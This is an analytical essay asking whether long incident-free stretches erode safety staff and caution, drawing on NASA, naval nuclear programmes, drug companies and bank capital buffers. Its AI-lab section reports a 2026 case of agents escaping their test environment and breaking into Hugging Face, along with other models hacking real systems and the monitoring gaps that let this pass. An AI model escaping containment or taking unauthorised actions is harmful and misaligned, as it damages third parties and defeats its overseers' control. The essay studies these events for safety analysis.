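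In 1995, a committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended reducing the safety organisation "without reducing safety". NASA's outside safety panel replied that this suggested complacency, but NASA accepted the committee's advice and handed much of the work to a private contractor.

A 1989 estimate by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, put the shuttle's reliability at between 97% and 99% per flight. The shuttle completed 87 missions in a row between its return to flight after the loss of Challenger and the loss of Columbia. If each mission had a 98% chance of success, the chance of 87 successes in a row was 0.98⁸⁷, or about 17%. At 99% it was 42%. The record was therefore some evidence that the shuttle was safer than the middle of the estimate, but only weak grounds for confidence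 that it was very safe. In September 2001, a senior NASA official testified that improvements had reduced the risk by more than a factor of five. After the loss of Columbia, the shuttle had been lost twice in 113 flights, a rate of 1.8%, which is within the 1% to 3% that the 1989 estimate implied.

In 1996, NASA moved control of the shuttle programme from headquarters back to the Johnson Space Center, where it had been before the Challenger accident. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the programme, objected that headquarters had managed it for ten years without a mishap, and he saw no reason to change. He lost the argument and resigned. O'Connor took the clean record as evidence that the safeguard was working, while others took it as a sign that NASA could manage with less oversight.

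The staffing figures show how much the whole shuttle programme shrank:

| Shuttle workforce | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| Total | 30,091 | 17,462 | −42% |

These figures cover everyone who worked on the shuttle, so they can't show whether NASA cut safety staff more than other staff. The evidence about safety staff is mostly qualitative. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that NASA had eliminated safety positions and cut mandatory inspection points by more than half, and that careers in safety had lost prestige. Prestige matters for selection because ambitious people may avoid jobs with little chance of advancement.

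Budget pressure is a rival explanation. The shuttle's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power in the decade before the accident. The Cold War had ended, NASA's overall budget was flat, and the new space station was taking money from the shuttle. Managers under that much pressure might have cut safety work even if they were as worried as ever. Success probably made the cuts easier to justify, but the Board's history isn't enough to separate the two causes.

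The evidence on who left is mixed too. O'Connor is a clear example of a cautious leader who resigned during a quiet stretch, but he returned in 2002, before Columbia, to lead safety for the whole agency. Roy Bridges, the director of the Kennedy Space Center, threatened to resign unless NASA reversed cuts to staff there, especially safety staff. By early 2000, NASA's leaders had concluded from studies that the cuts had gone too far, and they announced several hundred new hires. So people who objected could still have influence, and NASA began to rebuild its workforce without a disaster prompting it.

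NASA also appointed new directors at its Johnson, Marshall and Kennedy centres after Challenger, but the Board found that the old culture persisted. If that is right, selection was not the main cause of NASA's failures, since different people in the same jobs went on to make similar mistakes. Replacing a lab's leaders after a serious incident might also achieve little if safety staff still depend for money and promotion on the teams they check.

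### How long the alarm lasts

NASA could be an unusual case, so Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler looked for the same cycle in the drug industry. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), they developed a theory from the two shuttle accidents and tested it with data on every company that introduced a drug approved by the Food and Drug Administration in the United States between 1997 and 2004.

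Their theory is that a serious error pushes a company towards safety and away from other aims, such as efficiency or innovation. As the effect on safety weakens over time, other activities recover and lead to later errors. The data on drug companies supported this.

The study is better evidence than a single disaster because it includes all the companies in an industry, not only those that became famous for failing. But it concerns what companies focus on, not who holds power inside them. A drug company could return to innovation while its safety staff kept their rank, or because the same managers had changed their minds. For AI labs, the closest parallel is a change in priorities that follows a shock and fades as the shock recedes. The study doesn't directly support the idea that cautious staff leave in the meantime.

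A later simulation shows how such a cycle can work. In Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, an error raises the attention that managers pay to safety, and attention then drains away at a rate proportional to its current level. Without new errors, the attention left after t years is

A(t) = A₀ × e^(−t/T)

where A₀ is the level just after the error and T sets how slowly attention fades. If T is three years, 37% of the attention remains after three years and 14% after six. Knowledge follows attention with a delay, and the chance of another error rises as knowledge falls.

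The model assumes that attention fades and uses no new data, so it can't confirm that assumption. But it does point to a difficulty for careful organisations. Those that emphasise safety more have fewer errors, so they learn less from failure. A very safe organisation therefore needs some other source of lessons to stay safe.

### Organisations that stayed careful

The US Navy and the Department of Energy jointly run the Naval Reactors programme, which is responsible for nuclear propulsion in ships and submarines. By 2003, the programme had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. If the accident rate stayed constant, the method used earlier for quiet years rules out a rate above about 1 in 1,800 per reactor per year, at 95% confidence. This record is far stronger evidence of safety than a few years without an incident at an AI lab.

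Naval Reactors had never had a reactor accident, so it studied accidents at other organizations. From 1996 it taught more than 5,000 of its staff about the loss of Challenger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that senior NASA managers had recently attended the 143rd session of that seminar. NASA had not used its own past accidents to train new engineers or future managers in this way.

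The programme also took steps to keep caution from depending on individuals' memories. Its director served for at least eight years, and it recorded the reason for every technical requirement, so that a newcomer who wanted to drop a rule could find out why it existed. Leaders asked for dissent, and if nobody disagreed with a proposal, management had to examine it critically itself.

But the most important difference from NASA was probably who had the authority to say no on safety. NASA's shuttle managers, who had to meet budgets and launch dates, controlled both engineering and safety. At Naval Reactors, a separate technical authority controlled the safety requirements. Managers in SUBSAFE, the Navy's programme for preventing submarines from flooding, could not relax a requirement without approval from both the body that set it and the body that checked compliance. SUBSAFE was also relatively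 immune to budget pressure. The Navy started it two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, and it was still operating forty years later.

Independent checkers can also work outside the organisation they check. The Aerospace Corporation, a research organisation funded by the American government, reviews Air Force rockets from the design stage and sends a formal letter when it judges one ready for launch. It doesn't face the Air Force's deadlines or costs. The Board reported that 2.9% of launches with this process failed, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. Different rockets and bigger budgets may explain some of that gap.

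Civilian industries have other ways to keep risk controllers busy and relevant when nothing goes wrong. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. The regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional breaches that pilots report promptly. These reports give safety staff a steady supply of problems to solve. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the other operators must also contribute, so each has a financial reason to care whether its competitors are careful.

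It is hard to know which of these features led to the good records, because the Board chose the Navy programmes and the Aerospace Corporation for those records and did not look for organisations that had the same features and failed anyway. Unlike any frontier lab, the Navy could also keep a submarine in port for another month without losing customers to a rival.

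## What does the record of AI labs show, before and after July 2026?

The record only weakly supports the claim that long incident-free stretches select AI lab staff for risk tolerance. Cautious people left OpenAI during the incident-free stretch, but some of them moved to other labs, and OpenAI later hired more people like them. Before the serious incident of July 2026, OpenAI's staff missed warnings for weeks, which suggests that its safety capacity had fallen behind the risks it faced. But the company paused some of its own training within a month of the incident, under the same chief executive, which looks more like learning than selection.

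This evidence is about AI labs directly, so it doesn't rely on analogy. But most of it is news reports and statements by people with a stake in the outcome, and it covers departures far better than promotions.

### The departures of 2020 to 2024

In late 2020 and early 2021, a group of senior OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic, largely because they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how to develop AI safely. These departures don't fit the claim well, because the incident-free stretch can't have caused them. They happened almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when that stretch had not yet begun.

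The departures of 2024 fit the selection hypothesis better. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products and that the team had struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received anywhere near the promised 20%.

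Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who resigned that year, estimated in August 2024 that OpenAI's staff working on the long-term safety of very powerful AI had fallen from about 30 people to about 16. If that is right, almost half of this small group left within months. The broken promise matters too, because a safety team that lacks computing power can do less work even if no one leaves.

But the incident-free stretch had lasted only a year and a half by then. During that time, in November 2023, OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. People who lose a power struggle often leave, regardless of how much time has passed since the last accident.

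These people also showed little sign of having grown calm. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) described significant concern among workers at leading labs two months before Sutskever and Leike resigned. Some staff evidently still saw the danger and were losing arguments about it.

According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of its cautious approach to GPT-2, a model from 2019. He argued that a new OpenAI post on safety tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under such a rule, an employee who suspects a danger but can't prove it would always lose the argument, while keeping the same job and salary. Brundage was criticising a statement of principle, though, not a record of decisions.

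### Did cautious people leave the field?

Some of the people who left OpenAI went to other labs. Leike joined Anthropic the same month he left, and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Brundage stayed outside the labs, where they could criticise releases but had no say in them.

When cautious staff move between labs, each lab's share of cautious people changes, but the industry's total does not. Suppose two labs each employ 100 cautious and 100 bold people, and 40 of the cautious ones move from the first lab to the second. The first is now 37.5% cautious and the second 58%, while the industry is still evenly split. If the danger comes mainly from the least careful lab, the move has increased it even though nobody left the field. If other labs copy the more careful one, the move may have reduced it.

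Cautious people also moved to OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni describe their careers in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they wrote after OpenAI dismissed them in the autumn of 2026. Korbak had worked at Anthropic. Wang had led a team at the British government's AI safety institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies AI systems that pursue aims their developers didn't intend.

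Late in the incident-free stretch, OpenAI was still recruiting people who had spent years working on the dangers of AI. A lab that selected strongly against cautious people would probably not have hired them, and they would have had little reason to apply. Hiring can restore much of a lab's caution after experienced staff leave, though it can't replace everything they took with them.

Founding a rival lab isn't in itself a sign of caution. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) covers staff moves connected with several companies, including xAI, Mistral and Thinking Machines Lab, as well as the origins of Anthropic. The Associated Press article *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have had high-profile resignations over safety in recent years.

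Good data on headcount and retention would settle much of this, but labs do not routinely publish how many safety staff they employ or how long those people stay. Headcount alone would mislead, because a team of 50 that loses 20 people and hires 70 has doubled in size but lost 40% of its experienced members. To test the claim, a lab would have to publish departures among safety staff alongside departures among everyone else.

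### "Deep believers"

An interview study from late in the quiet stretch suggests that selection occurs when people join the labs. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs and four had previously worked at one. Participants at the labs said that "deep believers" often join from academia.

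These people believe in the power of AI, and especially in the prospect of AI systems that speed up AI research. We can infer little about their risk tolerance from that belief, because someone who expects AI to become enormously powerful may be keener than others to build it, more afraid of it, or both. Of the 25 participants, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and people at the labs engaged with the idea more than academics did. Labs may therefore attract people who rate the danger highly and are willing to work on AI anyway, in which case they would differ from outsiders more in their taste for risk than in their beliefs about it.

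The interviews also count against the simplest version of the first link. After almost three quiet years, lab staff reported regular discussions of these risks at work. One said that leaders raised the subject themselves, although leaders give up much less by encouraging discussion than by delaying a release.

A former lab researcher gave a different explanation, that insiders were confident because they had seen one argument after another that progress would stall turn out to be false. That experience is a sound basis for judging how fast AI improves, but it could also make people quicker to dismiss the next warning, even if it is about harm rather than speed.

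Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. The sample was not random, and only one person identified the themes in the transcripts. Interviews from a single summer can't show whether attitudes had changed since 2022.

### What the labs promised on paper

Published safety policies loosened somewhat during the quiet stretch, though competition may explain this better than the lack of incidents does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve companies' policies and found that most neglected risk culture. Eight companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored 10% or less for what the graders call challenge functions, meaning people or groups who can push back against management.

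OpenAI scored 50% on challenge, among the highest scores, because it has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews dangerous capabilities and advises leaders. But its policy lets leaders decide without the group. OpenAI scored 25% for protecting people who speak up, because it had a whistleblower policy but did not commit in its framework to protecting whistleblowers from retaliation.

Revisions to companies' commitments are more informative than low scores, which don't show that anything got worse because a company may never have had the safeguard. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped its promise to let outsiders test its safeguards. A new version of Google DeepMind's policy allowed the company to consider how much risk a model added compared with competitors' models. Anthropic later removed its commitment to pause unilaterally and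 published a long explanation.

If the claim is true, labs should loosen their commitments as quiet years pass. But these two changes look more like the result of commercial pressure than of fading fear. A rule that compares a lab's risk with its rivals' makes sense only because there are rivals, and a lab worried about pausing alone is worried about being overtaken. Anthropic made one of the changes even though its founders thought OpenAI too careless, which also suggests commercial pressure. However, published policies can differ from what labs do, and a lab may tighten its practice while loosening its wording.

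### Seven weeks of warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack.

The relevant evidence for the claim is who at OpenAI noticed the danger and what they did. The main dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026).

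| Date in 2026 | What people saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent communicating without permission, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff investigated and decided that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An outage led to a security response. Its leaders did not grasp what the agents had been doing. Staff made repairs and later resumed the tests |
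| 11 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm led OpenAI to the agents, and staff then connected them with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

About six weeks passed between the first observation and the break-in, and OpenAI took another week to discover what had happened. An internal team noticed the problem in May, so the company still had people who would spot one. Communication failed between the people who saw the problem and the people who could stop it. NASA had a similar failure before the Challenger accident.

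OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company already had tools for detecting what a model intended but had not used them on this test because it underestimated the model, according to 杨's Chinese news report *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

Underestimating a danger fits the first link of the claim, but it doesn't show that years without incidents had made anyone calmer, because a lab in its first year can underestimate a new model as easily as a lab in its fourth. OpenAI monitored many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but its exposure had spread to a kind of test that the monitors didn't cover. That is what the fourth link describes, and it can happen even while safety capacity grows.

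The most revealing decision came on 27 June, when people looked at the evidence and let the test continue. They may have been complacent or overworked, or they may have made a reasonable judgement from poor information. OpenAI's technical report doesn't settle which. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the report contains no reasoning from employees.

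An outside investigation couldn't fill the gap. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, had six days to examine the agents' activity. According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), OpenAI restricted the researchers to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That period excluded both the first warning and the discovery.

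Other organisations had similar incidents, which makes OpenAI's staffing a less convincing cause. In the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had hacked real systems during testing. 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that Britain's AI safety institute saw models from Anthropic and OpenAI take unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine test. Anthropic had hired some of the people who left OpenAI over safety, and a government institute has no product to ship. A simpler explanation is that the models of 2026 could escape from tests that had held earlier ones, and that these organisations all adjusted too late.

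Staffing could still have affected how bad the OpenAI incident got. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called it "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier documented cases of models misbehaving. Even so, it did little harm for a shock. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customers' data, and calls it a "warning shot". It tested whether a lab would notice danger in time, but barely tested whether one could cope with a disaster.

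### The disputed end of the Preparedness team

At the end of July, within two weeks of the discovery, OpenAI reorganised the people who assess catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which judged whether models posed such risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report and added that an OpenAI spokesperson had denied it, saying the team still existed, though the Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

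The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggest. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, such as biological and cyber risks. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

If the Financial Times is right, a count of departures would not show this kind of change, because risk controllers can keep their jobs while nobody is left with an overview of the risks. But spreading them across teams could also bring them closer to the work and make them more effective. OpenAI's safety staff also report to someone whose job is safety, unlike NASA's before Challenger.

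The timing of this reorganisation fits the claim poorly, because risk controllers should lose standing during calm years and regain it after a shock, and the reorganisation came just after one. The company described it as streamlining before it sold shares to the public, which suggests commercial motives. It may also have planned the change before anyone knew about the break-in.

### Slowing down

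The main explanations make different predictions about what comes after a shock.

| Explanation | What should happen soon after a shock |
|---|---|
| Selection in the quiet years | Cautious staff regain standing, but the lab recovers slowly because many of them have gone |
| Learning | The same leaders quickly become more careful |
| Commercial pressure | Cautious staff continue to lose arguments while competition stays as strong |
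| Dilution by new hires | The mix of staff barely changes until the lab hires differently |

OpenAI quickly became more careful. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold at the end of August. The company also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, the work of making models pursue the aims their developers intend.

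New alarm rules reversed the burden of proof by requiring staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, before the change, staff investigated an alarm and let the test continue. The new rule is nearly the opposite of the standard Brundage criticised in 2025, under which a release would go ahead unless someone could prove the danger. However, the new rule covers activity inside the lab, not releases.

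None of this was free. OpenAI estimates that monitoring costs about 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use. (That has nothing to do with the 20% promised in 2023, which was a share of the company's whole supply at the time. If the monitored work took up a tenth of a lab's computing power, monitoring it would cost 2% of the total.)

Commercial pressure continued in the meantime. 刘 reports that OpenAI's revenue grew from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Investors were disappointed, and Anthropic reported over $11.5 billion for the same quarter. If a company slows down in that position, competition is not the only influence on its decision.

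But by then OpenAI also believed that its coming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety policy, a level that requires protections during development and not just before release. Altman told reporters that no single event had led to the pause and that research findings had accumulated. The company might therefore have paused even without the break-in. Some readers of the announcement suspected that it was marketing or a cover story for a disappointing training run, and outsiders can't easily rule out either.

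If the pause was sincere, it is evidence for learning over selection, because Altman had run OpenAI throughout the quiet stretch, apart from a few days in 2023, and changed course without being replaced. It doesn't rule out selection, because moving people onto safety work in August doesn't give them the experience of those who left in 2024. OpenAI said the work had significantly delayed its research, but it is unclear how much shorter the delays would have been with a larger or more experienced safety staff.

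OpenAI's decisions about Astra were mixed. It released GPT-6 Astra in September, although Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, noted concerns that the model was harder to monitor. At the end of that month, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The shelving is the clearest sign that safety tests could stop a launch at OpenAI, at least when a scare had occurred ten weeks earlier.

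### Those who signed and those who resigned

In July 2026, after the break-in, employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for "pacing", which means slowing the most advanced development so that safety can catch up. Korbak and colleagues put the number of OpenAI signatories at 394.

That is a lot of people to sign a request that their employer slow down, though still a minority of OpenAI's staff. The signatures don't show how many of them had been worried all along, which would be evidence against strong selection, and how many had just become frightened because of the break-in, which would be evidence of learning.

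Wang coined the term "pacing", and by late August OpenAI was using it to describe its own policy. The company had adopted the language of a risk controller's proposal within weeks of a shock, as we would expect if the claim were true.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on 9 September that he had resigned because he feared AI could cause human extinction. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in, an accident at another lab, contributed to his decision.

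The claim is that cautious people leave when things are calm, so it doesn't account for this. If shocks also drive them out, a lab could lose safety capacity when it most needs it. The people who leave then may be convinced that no lab can do the work safely, and a lab can't win them back by hiring more safety staff.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that people had resigned with such warnings before, but this time key staff who stayed endorsed the view.

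Hubinger is therefore a counterexample to a strong version of the claim. He openly agreed that the danger was grave, yet held a senior research job at a frontier lab after more than three quiet years. But leading alignment research doesn't necessarily bring a say over releases, so his position is stronger evidence that Anthropic tolerated someone with his views than that he had influence there.

Coxon may also have gained influence by leaving. In the following days, public attention to AI risk surged and the heads of frontier labs called for a slowdown. A count of staff alone would show a loss of caution, even though the resignation may have made the industry more careful for a time.

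### Three dismissals

In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. All three worked on safety or alignment, and Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the break-in. Korbak had also been the technical contact for METR.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published the details.

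The three said OpenAI had given them different reasons for their firing, according to NPR and Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said he was told, with nothing in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Wang said the reason was her access to an executive's email. She had been given the access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported it when she accidentally opened a sensitive message. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

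They deny leaking company secrets to the press and say they worked within the rules at the time. They add in their letter that OpenAI was still writing policies for the investigation during the investigation itself. That could explain why both sides believe they were right, since conduct that seemed normal in August might have been against the rules by October.

Three risk controllers lost their jobs, but this is weaker evidence for the claim's third link than it first appears. It happened less than three months after a serious incident, when, under the claim, people like them should be in their strongest position. And OpenAI's head of safety delivered the news to Korbak, so this was not a case of a product manager removing an obstacle.

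The shock itself may have caused the conflict, even without a long incident-free stretch before it. The investigation gave safety staff unusual access to sensitive material and unusually close contact with outsiders, while lawyers, state attorneys general and investors were watching the company. Any of that could make a nervous employer stricter about sharing information, whether or not it wanted to get rid of cautious people. On the researchers' account, the stated reason for the dismissals was a pretext, and a company under scrutiny punished those who spoke most freely to outsiders.

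As with Paul Moore's dismissal from HBOS, outsiders can't tell which account is right, but what colleagues conclude may matter more. The letter describes staff who are now afraid to speak, and Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns could be next. If people at OpenAI believe that, the most outspoken ones may leave or stop speaking up, even if the company's account is true.

OpenAI replied that it agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and that it did not dismiss people for raising concerns. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with outside evaluators, but in November it announced agreements with METR and three other assessors.

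### A resignation that blames the pace

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned at about the same time and explained why in The Atlantic. As quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026), he called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but said the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care he thinks necessary.

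Robinson, an insider, gave an explanation closer to commercial pressure than to selection. He did not blame reckless colleagues who had risen to the top, though he may have been too polite to criticise individuals.

He also wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error and that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable. Robinson wanted labs to copy nuclear plants, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

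### What one case can show

Hubinger's position at Anthropic and OpenAI's hiring in 2025 show that quiet years don't always drive cautious people out of the labs, but quiet years may still make such people somewhat more likely to leave. Testing that would require comparing many labs, or the same labs over several cycles of quiet years followed by incidents.

Only one such cycle has begun so far, and we have seen only its first months. Five years after the Challenger accident, NASA was planning budget cuts because of a perception that it had overreacted. If OpenAI's monitoring rules and safety staff are still in place in 2031 without another scare, that will be stronger evidence about the claim than anything the company did in August 2026.

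Departures also get far more attention than they deserve as evidence. The public record overrepresents people who resign in protest, because they write letters and essays about it. Even a prominent exit can be hard to interpret. Yicai, the Chinese outlet that published 刘's article, reported in August that Jeff Dean had left Google after almost 27 years, with several senior researchers, to start a company. Their departure was a major loss for Google, but it isn't evidence of how Google treats cautious staff.

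Safety teams are too small for departure counts to show whether a lab is selecting against caution. In the promotion model above, 15% of cautious staff and 10% of bold staff leave each year. A team of 100 would lose 15 people a year at the first rate and 10 at the second. Twelve departures in a year would be unremarkable at either rate, so an outsider could not tell the two apart even with a complete count.

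Promotions matter more in that model and are much harder to observe. Labs announce few promotions below the top and never say who was passed over. OpenAI did not publicly name the executive in charge of its work on catastrophic risks until August 2026, when it wanted to rebut the story about the Preparedness team.

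## How do countercyclical buffers in banking work, and have they worked?

A countercyclical buffer makes banks build up a reserve in good years to use in bad ones. The best evidence comes from Spain, where such a reserve helped a great deal once the 2008 crisis began. But the reserve was far too small, and it didn't stop the boom that caused the crisis.

These reserves are money rather than staff, so they apply to AI labs only by analogy. They are relevant because they address the last step of the claim, that capacity is low when a shock hits, and because they don't depend on anyone inside the bank being cautious.

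### The formula

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its shareholders, so losses use it up before they reach depositors and other lenders. Regulators require capital to be at least a set percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones.

The countercyclical capital buffer is an extra requirement on top of that minimum. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), written by the body that sets international banking standards, explains how to calculate a starting figure. The authorities in each country add up everything that households and companies have borrowed, from any source, and divide it by GDP. They then subtract the long-run trend of that ratio. The difference is the credit-to-GDP gap, in percentage points, and it determines the buffer:

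- gap of 2 or less: buffer = 0
- gap between 2 and 10: buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8
- gap of 10 or more: buffer = 2.5%

Suppose private borrowing is 156% of GDP and its trend is 150%. The gap is 6 points, halfway between the thresholds, so the buffer is 2.5% × 4/8 = 1.25% of risk-weighted assets. A bank with €200 billion of such assets would need an extra €2.5 billion of capital.

The authorities can set a different figure if they explain why. They give banks up to 12 months' notice of an increase, but a cut takes effect immediately. A bank that falls short faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses (Repullo and Saurina, 2011, *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III*).

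The same buffer rate applies to domestic and foreign banks' lending in a country, whether or not a bank contributed to the boom. That removes some of the advantage that Guttentag and Herring saw in ignoring a rare danger, because a reckless bank can't undercut its rivals by going without the buffer.

The buffer's main purpose is to let banks keep lending through a crisis. A bank whose losses push its capital towards the legal minimum may protect itself by refusing loans to sound companies, which deepens the recession and causes more losses. The buffer may also make credit more expensive during a boom, but the Basel Committee treats that as a side benefit.

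### Saving before anyone is worried

The buffer's most important feature is that the gap depends on how much people have borrowed, not on how worried anyone is. Disaster myopia makes bankers feel safest late in a boom, which is when the gap is usually large. The Basel Committee's figures for Britain show how this would have worked before 2008. The last column is calculated with the formula.

| Quarter | Borrowing, % of GDP | Trend | Gap | Buffer under the formula |
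|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2004 | 121.4 | 121.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Mid-2004 (third quarter) | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| Early 2006 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31% |
| Third quarter of 2006 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| Third quarter of 2007 | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| Early 2009 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The formula would have produced a buffer three years before Britain's banking crisis began in the third quarter of 2007. But if authorities had given a full year's notice, the maximum requirement would have come into force only in the quarter the crisis began.

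The Basel Committee also considered simpler signals, including bank losses, but rejected the absence of losses as a reason to build the buffer. Losses are low throughout good times, so they don't show whether an expansion is mild or dangerous. A rule based on low losses would require very large buffers early in every expansion. A count of years without an accident has the same defect, since it doesn't measure how much could go wrong.

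The British result is not an independent test of the formula, because the committee chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 partly so that the buffer would have reached its maximum before major past crises, including this one. The formula also misses dangers from abroad. German and Japanese banks got into trouble in 2007 and 2008 because of their exposure to other countries. In the year before the trouble began, the average gap was about −11 in Germany and about −6 in Japan, so neither country would have had a buffer.

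### Spain's early version

Spain started ten years before the Basel Committee published its guidance. From 2000, the Bank of Spain required banks to make "dynamic provisions", which are sums set aside from profits for losses that have not yet shown up in any particular loan. Trucharte and Saurina, in *Spanish Dynamic Provisions*, give the formula, which in simplified form is:

yearly addition = α × growth in lending + β × total lending − provisions for specific bad loans

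Here β is the average yearly provisions for bad loans over a whole credit cycle. For loans to small companies, α was 1.8% and β was 0.65%.

Suppose a bank's loans to small companies grow by €10 billion in a good year, to €100 billion, and it needs only €0.2 billion to cover specific bad loans. It adds 0.18 + 0.65 − 0.2 = €0.63 billion to the reserve. The next year is bad. Lending doesn't grow, and the bank needs €2 billion to cover specific bad loans. The formula now gives 0.65 − 2 = −€1.35 billion. If the reserve holds that much, the bank withdraws it, and only €0.65 billion comes out of its profits.

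No official has to declare a boom or a crisis for this to happen. In the good years, though, the provisions took between 15% and 20% of banks' pre-provision profits, according to Trucharte and Saurina. The reserve reached almost €26 billion at the end of 2007, about 1.1% of the lending it covered. By the end of 2012, banks had used 87% of it.

*Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply* (Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, 2017) measured how the reserve affected borrowers. Banks with large reserves might also have had healthier customers, so the researchers compared loans to the same company at the same time from banks that the rules had affected differently. They could do this because many Spanish companies borrow from several banks. They used the Bank of Spain's register of nearly all business loans, which covers more than 100,000 companies and 175 banks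 in any given year.

When the requirement took effect in 2000, banks that had to set aside more cut their lending more. An early version of the study, Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2012), found that this hardly hurt companies. Companies replaced the lost credit within three quarters, apparently from other lenders, and their employment and survival didn't suffer.

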